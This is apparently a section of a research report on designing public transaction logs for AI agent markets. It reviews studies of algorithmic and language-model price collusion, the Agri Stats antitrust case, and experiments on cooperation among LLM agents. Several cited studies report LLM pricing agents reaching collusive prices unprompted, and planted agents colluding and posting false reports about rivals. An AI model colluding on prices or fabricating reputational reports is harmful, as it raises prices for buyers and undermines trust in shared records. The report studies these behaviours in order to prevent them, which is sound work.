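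In 2012, Chile required petrol stations to post their prices on a government website and update them within 15 minutes of any change. The rule took effect at different times in different areas, so Luco (2019) could compare them in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* Margins rose by 9% on average. They rose least, and in some places fell, where drivers searched most for cheap petrol. Both drivers and rival stations read the website, and the effect on prices depended on which group used it more. In an appendix, Luco models this with two quantities, the share of informed consumers and the time firms take to observe a rival's deviation (L in the formula above).

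Elsewhere, a similar disclosure rule reduced German fuel prices by roughly 1–2%, and another reduced supermarket prices in Israel. Buying agents can compare hundreds of offers with almost no effort, so agent markets may resemble the parts of Chile where drivers searched most. However, a buyer can get current offers by asking the sellers. A history of what other customers paid, like the one the Danish authority published, is less useful to the buyer, apart from some help in haggling, and it lets rivals see exactly who has been giving discounts.

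### Pricing by learning algorithms

Economists began to worry around 2015 that pricing software might learn to collude. According to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), the subject became heated with the work of Calvano and colleagues (2020). They had pairs of simple programs learn by trial and error what to charge. Each program could see the last prices of both. The programs learned to price above the competitive level and to respond to a price cut with a temporary price war. Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, and later researchers found that the result was sensitive to the programs' settings.

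Newer algorithms learn faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) found that two sellers that saw only market prices and their own profits could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds. In 36% of simulations, the sellers had learned punishments that made a one-round price cut unprofitable. In the rest, a price cut would typically have raised profits by only hundredths of a percent, so the high prices were stable enough even without an effective threat of punishment.

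Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer published an early study of language models as price setters in 2024. As *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts, the models reached high prices and profits without being told to collude, and small changes to the prompt made a large difference. The models seemed to avoid price cuts partly because rivals might retaliate. When the researchers inserted concerns about price wars into a model's written reasoning, it set significantly higher prices.

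### What changes when agents can't see rivals' prices

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful evidence for designing a log in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, because they varied what the agents could see. They scored prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit. In the baseline, each agent set a price every round after reading a round-by-round history that included its rival's prices, and prices ended up near 1.

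Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the score, as did replacing the detailed history with a summary. Doing both lowered it further. The lowest score, 0.13, came from agents that also assigned probabilities to a range of prices and revised this choice only every 50 rounds. Shortening the detailed history made no difference, so letting old price entries lapse would not help. This fits the theory, since colluding sellers need to see recent prices but have little use for old ones. Each version had only five runs and the results varied widely between them, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

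When agents saw detailed histories and rivals' prices, 96–99% of their written notes discussed the opponent, for example how to avoid a price war, compared with 3–6% when histories were summarized and rivals' prices were hidden.

In a market where the cheapest seller takes every sale, buyers kept 15% of the gains from trade when sellers read detailed histories that included rivals' prices. They kept 95% when sellers read summaries of their own results and revised their prices less often. One agent that read the detailed histories also played against a simple rule that raised its price after each sale and lowered it after each round without one. The agent was matching the rule's price by round 3, and both reached the highest allowed price by round 21.

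Hiding prices does not always prevent collusion, though. In one pairing, Bichler and colleagues let only one agent see its rival's prices. The price averaged 0.26, compared with 0.356 when both agents could see each other's prices. The ceiling was 0.36, and the competitive range ended at about 0.13. The agent without access saw from its own sales that buyers still accepted high prices, and it raised its own price too. These were single runs of 300 rounds, so they show only that this can happen.

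Differences between agents can also disrupt collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired an agent whose discount factor was 0.95 with one that cared only about immediate profit, and the impatient agent undercut its partner. The formula above predicts this, since a cartel member with δ = 0 would never keep to the cartel's price.

Sellers could also use a free-text field in a public log to send each other messages. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), language-model sellers colluded more when they could write to one another, although they often earned less when they did. Log entries should therefore have only fixed fields, even though this would prevent agents from explaining unusual outcomes there.

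### How competition law treats the exchange of recent prices

In a current US case, the Justice Department and six states sued Agri Stats, a company that collected data from competing meat processors and sold them reports on one another. The suit was brought under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts have usually treated an exchange of information as evidence of a hidden agreement to fix prices. *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (WilmerHale, 2026) points out that this case challenged the exchange itself, a theory American agencies rarely use.

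In its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), the Justice Department lists features that make an exchange more dangerous. A naive shared log has most of them:

| Feature | Agri Stats, as alleged | A public log with readable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | Prices, output, costs and margins | Price and quantity of every deal |
| Granular | Nearly every product, with participants named | Every deal, with both parties named |
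| Recent | Weekly reports, 6 to 13 days old | Within the hour |
| Reliable | Taken from the processors' accounts and audited | Signed by both parties and witnessed |
| One-sided | Not for sale to meat buyers | Open to everyone |

Reliable records can make collusion easier, but integrity and completeness are the purpose of a shared log. In its complaint, printed in the Federal Register as *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), the government argued that checking the data for accuracy and completeness removed distrust among competitors and cheating on agreements, two common obstacles to coordination. Agri Stats also required processors to submit data on all their facilities before they could see any reports. A log designer who requires complete histories for good reasons would impose much the same rule.

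The government's economist estimated that pork prices fell by up to 14.7% when pork processors stopped taking part in Agri Stats' reports, and turkey prices by up to 13.6%. Bacon prices rose by over 20% after Agri Stats began reporting on bacon, and fell by about 8.6% after it stopped. Processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price that the reports marked as low as to cut one marked as high. These are the plaintiffs' estimates, and no court has tested them, because the parties settled shortly before a trial set for May 2026.

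The proposed settlement bans Agri Stats's sales reports and most data on single companies or facilities. The remaining data must be at least 45 days old on average, and data on production decisions at least 90 days old. In a report that covers half or more of the market, each statistic must combine data from at least three processors, none of which may supply more than 70% of it. Agri Stats may not publish rankings or lists of participants, and it must sell most of its reports to buyers as well. The settlement still needs the court's approval, but an order from May already binds Agri Stats to its terms.

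The settlement doesn't decide whether a fully public log would be lawful. In Agri-Pulse's *Proposed settlement would limit Agri Stats reporting*, the critic Hepner objects that it leaves publicly shared data unrestricted and so gives processors an incentive to share more in public. A log that anyone can read would count as publicly shared data, and the Danish case suggests that giving buyers access doesn't always protect them.

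### Keeping prices and sales volumes out of the log

The simplest defence is to log how sellers treat customers but not what they charge. Each entry would contain the outcome, such as "delivered as agreed", and a hash of the signed terms. If the parties disagree about the outcome, they show the terms to whoever judges the dispute.

Hiding the value of past deals makes enforcement harder. Readers can't tell whether a seller earned its record on tiny orders, so reputation farming becomes easier. Entries could instead give the value in broad bands, such as $1 to $10 and $10 to $100. A price cut from $2.50 to $2.00 would stay within one band, so the log wouldn't reveal it. Zero-knowledge proofs can give more precise information while still hiding individual prices, for instance by showing that a seller's past deals add up to more than some amount.

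Sales volumes can reveal a price cut even when prices are hidden. In the example with four sellers, the one that undercuts goes from one deal per round to four. If the log publishes every agent's latest entry number with each checkpoint so that readers can detect missing entries, the other sellers can see the jump at once. To prevent this, the operator could release a seller's number only to an agent with a one-time permission signed by that seller, and readers could treat a refusal to sign as withheld history. Buyers would still learn whether the record was complete, though each deal would require one more message. Rivals could pose as buyers, but they would have to ask repeatedly, and a seller might notice.

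### Delaying the entries

Delaying log entries works against a cartel by lengthening L, but it also lets cheats go on cheating until readers see the first bad entry. With the usual numbers (b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.95 and permanent refusal), a cheat earns 3 per round instead of 2 for L rounds and nothing afterwards. Honesty is still the better choice if δ^L is at least c/b, which allows a delay of up to 21 rounds. A cartel of two breaks down at 14, so delaying every entry by 14 to 21 rounds would stop even two sellers from colluding and still deter cheating.

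Delaying all records would make cheating harder to deter, however. A cheat could harm 14 or more customers before anyone found out, and any stake or entry fee meant to deter disposable identities would have to cover all of them. Short penalties would also stop working, since an agent would gain more from 14 rounds of cheating than it would lose from three rounds of refusal. It makes more sense to publish conduct immediately and delay only the prices, if the log includes them.

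A delay also has to be long relative to how long the sellers expect the market to last. If there is a 5% chance each day that the market will end, a 45-day delay makes collusion impossible even for two sellers, because the chance that the market lasts 45 days is only 0.95⁴⁵, or 0.10. If the daily chance of ending is 0.1%, the chance of lasting 45 days is 0.999⁴⁵, or 0.956, and up to 22 sellers could still collude. In a stable industry, a 45-day delay would therefore do little to stop sellers from punishing price cuts. It probably does more to keep them from using the data in negotiations and day-to-day pricing.

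### Publishing only averages

A log could publish average prices so that buyers know what is normal. Averages don't weaken enforcement if the conduct entries stay individual, but a cartel can still use them to detect price cuts. The government lets an Agri Stats subsidiary continue to sell price reports, and any new product category must include at least five processors, none with more than half of the sales. Suppose five sellers within those limits have agreed to charge 1.60, and the largest, with half of the sales, cuts its price to 1.40. The average drops to 1.50. The others can't be sure who cut its price, but they can still punish the cut by lowering their own prices for everyone.

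Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *Information exchange in cartels*, examine the exchange of aggregate data, which is generally legal, and note that one cartel switched from exchanging individual sales figures to exchanging only totals. When there are only two firms, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's, so the Japanese authority refused to let two makers of titanium sponge exchange even totals. Averages are therefore safest for products with many sellers, and when their release is delayed. Operators could copy another condition of the settlement, under which the subsidiary can add a new category only after at least three buyers have asked for it.

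### Limiting who can read the log

An operator could let buyers, but not rival sellers, read a seller's entries. This is hard to enforce when the same agent buys in one deal and sells in the next, or when a seller can register a second identity as a buyer. The restriction also leaves fewer parties able to look for fabricated entries, so independent auditors would need access.

Access rules can backfire if they treat sellers differently. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied petrol retailers that had shared detailed, frequent price data until an antitrust settlement cut off one of them. Price competition then weakened. Their explanation is that a firm that can't see its rivals' prices can't react to them, which in effect commits it to its own price and can raise margins. If an operator excludes sellers from price data, it should exclude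 all of them.

The log's operator can also read the records, and it may want to help sellers collude if they are its best customers. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) models an intermediary that sees market demand or costs and discloses them selectively to maximise the sellers' collusive profit. Its best policy is to withhold exact values when they are high. For example, it reports low demand exactly but otherwise discloses only that demand is above some level, because sellers are most tempted to undercut each other when demand is high. A published rule that fixes which fields the operator releases, and when, would prevent this.

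Competition authorities need transaction details that rivals shouldn't have. Bichler and colleagues argue that regulators can't tell from average prices whether a price is stable and high or sellers are taking turns undercutting each other in a cycle, and that they need the price of each transaction. If the parties have to keep their signed terms for a few years, an authority can demand the terms and check them against the hashes in the log.

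## Testing a record system with people and with language-model agents

Price-setting agents behaved very differently depending on how much of a rival's history they could see, and agents deciding whether to cooperate may be just as sensitive. The theorems in earlier sections show that a good record makes cooperation possible among agents that read it correctly and expect others to do the same. Before launching a log, an operator can cheaply test whether real agents do this by using points instead of money.

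### Controls for a fair test

In the main version of the test, agents meet a new partner each round, see the record that the operator plans to publish, and choose whether to cooperate. Each of the other versions changes one thing.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Rematch agents every round, in a large group | Cooperation that rests on meeting the same partner again |
| End the game at random | Defection that spreads backwards from a known last round |
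| Run a version with rematching but no record | Crediting the record with cooperation that agents would have shown anyway |
| Run a version with a fixed partner | Blaming the record when the agents can't reciprocate at all |
| Change one feature of the record at a time | Confusing the effects of its length, depth and wording |
| Falsify a few entries at random | Cooperation that survives only while every record is spotless |
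| Plant agents that always defect | Cooperation that lasts only because nobody exploits it |

The group has to be too large for victims to deter cheats on their own. With a benefit of b = 3, a cost of c = 1 and a 0.95 chance of another round, the group needs at least 40 agents. If the operator falsifies 2% of entries, about a third of honest agents will have at least one false defection on their record after 20 rounds, enough to test whether the assessment rule forgives errors.

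In tests with people, a computer should choose the last round at random. With language models, the experimenter can play a fixed number of rounds without announcing it and weight each round's payoff by the chance that the game would have lasted that long. This gives the same expected payoff without the random variation caused by very short or very long games.

Planted defectors lower the average cooperation rate simply by defecting, so the experimenter should report the other agents' behavior separately. For example, *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) reports that adding persistent defectors to a five-round prisoner's dilemma cut the cooperation rate across all agents from 95.4% to 83.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 77.9% to 65.4% for GLM-4.7. If the defectors made up 13% of the GPT-5.5 group and 16% of the GLM-4.7 group, their own defections would account for the whole drop.

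The number of groups matters more than the number of decisions, because agents in the same group influence one another. If the cooperation rates of groups playing under the same rules have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an experimenter with three groups per version can reliably detect only differences of about 34 points or more. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 36 groups per version.

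Tests with language models also need to check whether the results depend on the wording of the prompt. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a suitable design, which keeps the payoffs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma fixed and varies the persona, the framing of the instructions and the format of the history, with 30 runs per condition. The model also plays against four simple programs: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that chooses at random and one that copies its partner's last move. A model that treats all four alike isn't responding to its partner's conduct, so a record of that conduct won't help it.

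*SODE* compared how often models cooperated with generous opponents and with extortionate ones. For a small reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem before answering), the gap was 53 percentage points. Adding a one-sentence reminder that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total widened the gap to 80 points.

The names of the actions matter too. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) had five small open models choose between "blue" (cooperate) and "yellow" (defect). Qwen 2.5 7B chose blue in all 100 rounds, both with a fixed partner and with changing ones. It may have been cooperating, or it may just have been biased toward the word "blue" or its position in the list. Swapping the labels in half of the runs would distinguish cooperation from bias.

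### What people do with a stranger's record

In *Cooperation through Image Scoring in Humans*, Wedekind and Milinski (2000) had students repeatedly decide whether to pay for another student to receive a larger sum. Recipients could not repay their donors, but donors saw whether a recipient had helped others and gave more often to those who had. This shows that people use such records. Measuring how much the records raise cooperation would require a comparison with groups that have none.

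*Cooperation among Strangers with Limited Information about Reputation* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2005) compared three levels of information about a recipient. Donors saw nothing, the recipient's last action, or that action and what the recipient's previous partner had done before it. Donors sometimes helped even without information, but much less often when helping was expensive. Seeing the last action raised cooperation when helping was expensive. Adding the previous partner's action raised it further, whether helping was cheap or expensive.

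Other human evidence favors simple records. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which rules based only on a person's own actions explained people's behavior better than standing did. People may therefore benefit from the extra information without applying a full standing rule to it.

In *Cooperation among Strangers under the Shadow of the Future*, Camera and Casari (2009) had people play a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, with changing partners and a random end. Showing everyone's actions without saying who had taken them did little to raise cooperation. Cooperation rose when the records identified the players, and also when players could pay to punish a partner. Players can learn from anonymous actions how common cheating is, but not whom to refuse. A group of four is small enough for players to rely on their memory of past dealings with each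 partner, so named records may add more cooperation in a large market than they did here.

Duffy and Ochs (2009) obtained the least encouraging result, in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*. Their participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma that ended after a random number of rounds, either with a fixed partner or with a new one each round. Some of those with changing partners also received information about each new partner's past. Cooperation became established among fixed pairs as they gained experience, but not among players with changing partners, even when they had this information.

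Records worked better in a trust game, where one player decides whether to entrust money to another, who can return part of the proceeds or keep everything. Duffy, Xie and Lee (2013), in *Social Norms, Information, and Trust among Strangers*, rematched players each period and found that trust was hard to sustain without records. Seeing a partner's past decisions raised both trust and repayment significantly, and longer histories worked best. When records carried a small fee, most players didn't buy them, but offering them still helped, apparently because a player tempted to cheat couldn't count on meeting a partner who hadn't looked.

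The difference between the last two experiments fits the theory that first-order records are enough when only one side can cheat, but not in a prisoner's dilemma like this one. The disclosure experiments also fit this theory, since records more than doubled mutual cooperation in a game where only the second mover had a record.

Gao and Raffo reproduce results on cooperation under rematching alone from Montero-Porras and colleagues (2022), whose participants played 100 rounds with the usual donation-game payoffs plus one point per round. Gao and Raffo report that people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. A record for strangers would have to close this gap of about 28 percentage points.

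### CoopEval's comparison of four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues ran the broadest comparison with language models, the *CoopEval* benchmark. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B in four games. These were a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game (contributing helps the group but leaves the contributor worse off) and a traveler's dilemma (each of two sellers gains by undercutting the other).

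Each game came in several versions. In one, agents kept the same partner. In another, partners changed at random and agents saw what had happened in each partner's last three rounds. A third version also showed agents the recent rounds of the partner's past partners, and of those partners' partners. In all three, the prompt stated an 80% chance of another round. The other two mechanisms, mediators and contracts, don't rely on history. A mediator is a program that plays for every agent that delegates its move. It follows a published plan, which can be to cooperate only if everyone delegates. A contract sets payments between the players that depend on their actions. Agents proposed the mediators and contracts and chose one by vote.

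The researchers proved that all these mechanisms can work. Their Theorem 1 applies to any Nash equilibrium of a one-off game and any outcome that is better for every player. Agents can reach the better outcome in subgame-perfect equilibrium with a mediator, with a contract, or, if another round is likely enough, with a fixed partner or deep histories. The proof for deep histories uses a standing rule. An agent becomes permanently bad if it fails to play its part when all its partners are good, and everyone reverts to the original equilibrium whenever a bad agent is present.

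That proof requires unlimited histories. For the three-round histories in the experiment, and for any record that omits the partners' own pasts, the researchers prove only a Nash equilibrium, a weaker result because the threat to punish need not be credible. In theory, the incentive to cooperate is still large. In their prisoner's dilemma, a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, a player who cheats gains 1 and loses 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 if partners refuse to cooperate with that player for three rounds.

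The benchmark's score sets universal defection at 0 and full cooperation at 1. Rescaling the average payoffs in each game gives these figures:

| | No mechanism | Fixed partner | Partner's rounds | Past partners' rounds too | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
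| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Visible histories did worse than a fixed partner in every game, and in the traveler's dilemma they did no better than having neither. The strength of the incentive doesn't explain the pattern. A player who cheats in the traveler's dilemma gains 1 and stands to lose 5.9 over three rounds, while one who cheats in the trust game gains 10 and stands to lose only 11.7, yet the trust game has the highest score.

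Part of that score is an artefact of the trust game. If the investor entrusts its money and the other agent keeps everything, they earn 0 and 20, an average of 10. They also average 10 when both cooperate, so cheating the investor scores the same as full cooperation. Without the trust game, the averages are 0.49 for a fixed partner, 0.21 for partners' rounds and 0.16 for the deeper histories, against 0.66 for mediators and 0.81 for contracts. The ranking stays the same, but histories look weaker and the gap between the two kinds of history shrinks.

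Contracts probably did best because they change the payoffs of the current round. If a defector in this prisoner's dilemma must pay its partner 2 points, defecting on a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, while cooperating earns 2. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the partner does, and an agent doesn't need to predict anyone's future behavior. But someone has to be able to collect the payment. An escrow service can do this for agents that trade through it, and a log can record the outcomes that trigger the payment.

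The researchers also simulated what happens when better-earning models spread through the population. Average scores rose to 0.99 with fixed partners and 1.00 with either mediators or contracts, but fell to 0.02 with no mechanism. They didn't do this for visible histories, because the method needs payoffs for each pairing of models and rematched agents don't have them. It is therefore unknown whether selection would raise scores under a record system or lower them further.

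### Why the models made poor use of histories

Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that contracts and mediators are easier to understand than a history, which an agent has to interpret and use to make predictions before deciding how to respond. The models' written reasoning fits this. When histories were visible, the models mentioned uncertainty about the other player's intentions in 58% of decisions, far more than under any other mechanism, and never appealed to reciprocity.

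Too much information could also be the problem. Tewolde and colleagues point to *The Memory Curse* (2026), a study of how longer recall erodes cooperation among language-model agents in repeated games. They also repeated their prisoner's dilemma with other settings. Since the score in that game is simply the share of cooperative moves, the results are easy to compare:

| Rounds shown | Chance of another round | Fixed partner | Partner's rounds | Past partners' rounds too |
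|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 85% | 49% | 54% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 86% | 54% | 47% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 77% | 41% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 84% | 32% | 41% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 85% | 42% | 41% |
| Average | | 83% | 44% | 44% |

The deeper histories did better in two settings and worse in three, and the averages are the same. In this game at least, the extra depth seems to have neither helped nor hurt. Having a fixed partner was an advantage in every row.

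Histories worked better when another round was less likely, which the researchers call counterintuitive because a shorter expected game should weaken the incentive to cooperate. The scoring may explain some of this. The first round carries 30% of the weight when the chance of another round is 0.7, but 13% when it is 0.9. The models cooperated more readily with partners that had no history yet, so giving early rounds more weight would raise the score even if the agents behaved the same way in both cases.

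A missing norm seems the most likely explanation for most of the shortfall. Tewolde observes that the agents saw histories but had no way to agree on how to interpret them. When a partner had defected in the previous round, models defected against it 80–100% of the time. If they did so even when that defection was a justified refusal, each agent that punished would have become a new target, as happens under scoring and shunning. A few unreliable agents could then damage everyone's records, whereas with fixed partners they damage only their own relationships.

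A direct test of this explanation would add a condition in which the experimenter applies a published assessment rule to the log and shows each agent only the rule and the verdict on its partner. Tewolde and colleagues leave explicit norms to future work. The closest existing evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who found that one-bit ratings worked much better when agents shared a convention for what the bits meant.

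The comparison has weaknesses besides the missing norm. Each combination of models ran only three times, and the researchers rely on aggregates because single results may not be significant. The baseline was a one-off game rather than repeated games with changing partners and no record, so the rise from 0.07 to 0.32 combines the effect of the histories with the effect of knowing that more rounds will follow. An example prompt shows an agent about to face the partner it has just played, so the agents weren't strictly strangers. This flaw is minor, because with these payoffs agents that remember only their own games with each partner can't sustain cooperation in groups larger than five, and the group in the example had at least ten. The experiment also had no planted errors or permanent defectors, which would probably have made visible histories look less effective.

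The choice of game also affects the results. In a stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, agents that saw their partners' past rounds earned 4.96 points on average, close to the 5 that full cooperation earns. The average was 4.33 with contracts and 3.67 with no mechanism. Histories may therefore be enough where agents mainly need reassurance that a stranger will cooperate.

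### Public messages in place of action histories

Zhu and colleagues got far better results with a different kind of record. Their agents play a donation game in which no pair meets twice. Under their system, ALIGN, the recipient of a donation posts a public message about the donor, in a tone ranging from praise to harsh criticism, and later donors read these messages before deciding. In the version without messages, agents know only their own experience.

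| Model | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with messages |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning) | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (chat) | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The first four are reasoning models. If the agents knew when the game would end, these models mostly defected even with messages, while some of the chat models kept cooperating. The reasoning models also cooperated more as the discount factor rose. Both patterns match the theory, which suggests that these models can work out how a public record affects their incentives.

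The messages include a judgment as well as a fact, so they supply some of the shared interpretation that raw histories lack. But this test differs from the earlier comparison in other ways too. The discount factor was 0.99 instead of 0.8, and each result is for a single model, whereas Tewolde and colleagues combined models with different habits. Each agent also made only four decisions as a donor, which leaves little time for disputes to spread. Three of the averages are uncertain by 16 to 24 points because each is based on five runs.

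ALIGN's agents did face planted defectors. When one agent always defected and never posted, the others cooperated with it less and less as bad reports accumulated. In a harder test, two agents always defected, praised each other and posted false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the colluders, because they checked the reports against their own experience. An agent that has never dealt with anyone mentioned in the reports can't do that, but it could check the reports against a tamper-evident log of actions.

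The experiment did not test fixed partners or plain action histories. It therefore shows that public messages work better than no record, but not that they work better than the kind of log described in earlier sections.

### Visible scores

*SODE* tested whether models respond to a stranger's public score. Five small open models played single rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against strangers who each had a score between −5 and 5 and a short history consistent with it. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high scorers than with low scorers. For the other models, which were trained mainly to follow instructions, the difference was 37 points.

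In half of the trials, the prompt stated that future opponents would see the model's choice, and in the other half that the choice was anonymous. Observation raised cooperation by 12 points among the reasoning models and 4 points among the others. When their choices were anonymous, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against a partner with a score of 5 than against one with a score of 4. A very good public score could thus make an agent a target when its partner's choice is anonymous.

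The test measures how these small models (7 to 12 billion parameters) react to being told about a reputation. The future opponents didn't exist, so the test doesn't show whether scores can sustain cooperation over time.

### Cooperation across generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an influential early test. Twelve agents running on the same model played 12 rounds of a donation game in which the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. Donors saw how much the recipient had given in its last round as a donor, how much its partner in that round had given before that, and so on, up to three steps back. After each game, the six richest agents survived, and six new ones wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

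Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous over the generations, Gemini 1.5 Flash groups hardly changed, and GPT-4o groups became less generous. Cooperation succeeded in only three of the five Claude runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50–54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that groups that start below some threshold end up defecting, which would fit the theory that a minority of cooperators must be large enough for others to benefit from joining it.

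Showing donors only the recipient's last action weakened the rise in cooperation for Claude and eliminated it for Gemini. This agrees with Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels but conflicts with the later benchmark, where deeper histories did not help. The format may matter, because a chain of three percentages is much easier to read than a branching tree of encounters.

Zhu and colleagues object that cooperation was not an equilibrium because the game had a finite number of rounds. This doesn't invalidate the result, because Vallinder and Hughes didn't tell the agents the number of rounds, to prevent them from reasoning backwards from a known last round. The agents did know that there would be a final round, and one evolved strategy included instructions for the last 14% of the game, which it could never apply. Telling the agents the chance of another round would have made their incentives clearer.

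Another problem is that new agents rewrote the survivors' strategies, and a model might make a strategy more generous with each rewriting even if generosity didn't help anyone survive. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, note that the design can't rule this out. Their own experiment, on arithmetic problems, included a condition in which agents were replaced at random. Accuracy in that condition rose from 38% to 67% over 25 rounds without any selection. The rise wasn't statistically significant across ten runs, but it is large enough to show why a test of evolving agents needs this control.

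### What the newest models leave open

The models in these cooperation experiments are from 2025 or earlier, except for GPT-5.5 in the October 2026 test with planted defectors. Neither that test nor Gao and Raffo's test from the same month settles whether newer models use strangers' histories better. The first used a short repeated game. In the second, agents were told that their partners would change but got no information about them.

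The small models in Gao and Raffo's test didn't behave like people either. Falcon, Gemma and Qwen cooperated at least 87% of the time with both fixed and changing partners, while Phi cooperated more with changing partners (50%) than with a fixed one (28%). The exact rates aren't very informative, because Gao and Raffo ran each model for only one series of 100 rounds per condition and, in the condition with changing partners, paired an agent that remembered its past with one that didn't. Still, an operator can't assume that results from people or from one model will carry over to another model.

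Stronger reasoning could push the results either way. Agents that understand their incentives better will defect more reliably when the record gives them no reason to cooperate, as the reasoning models did without messages. But they may also be better at following a published rule and at recognizing that others will follow it. The operator should therefore repeat the test whenever a widely used model changes, using the mix of models in the market. If agents cooperate much less under the record than with a fixed partner, the operator should first try replacing the raw history with a computed verdict.
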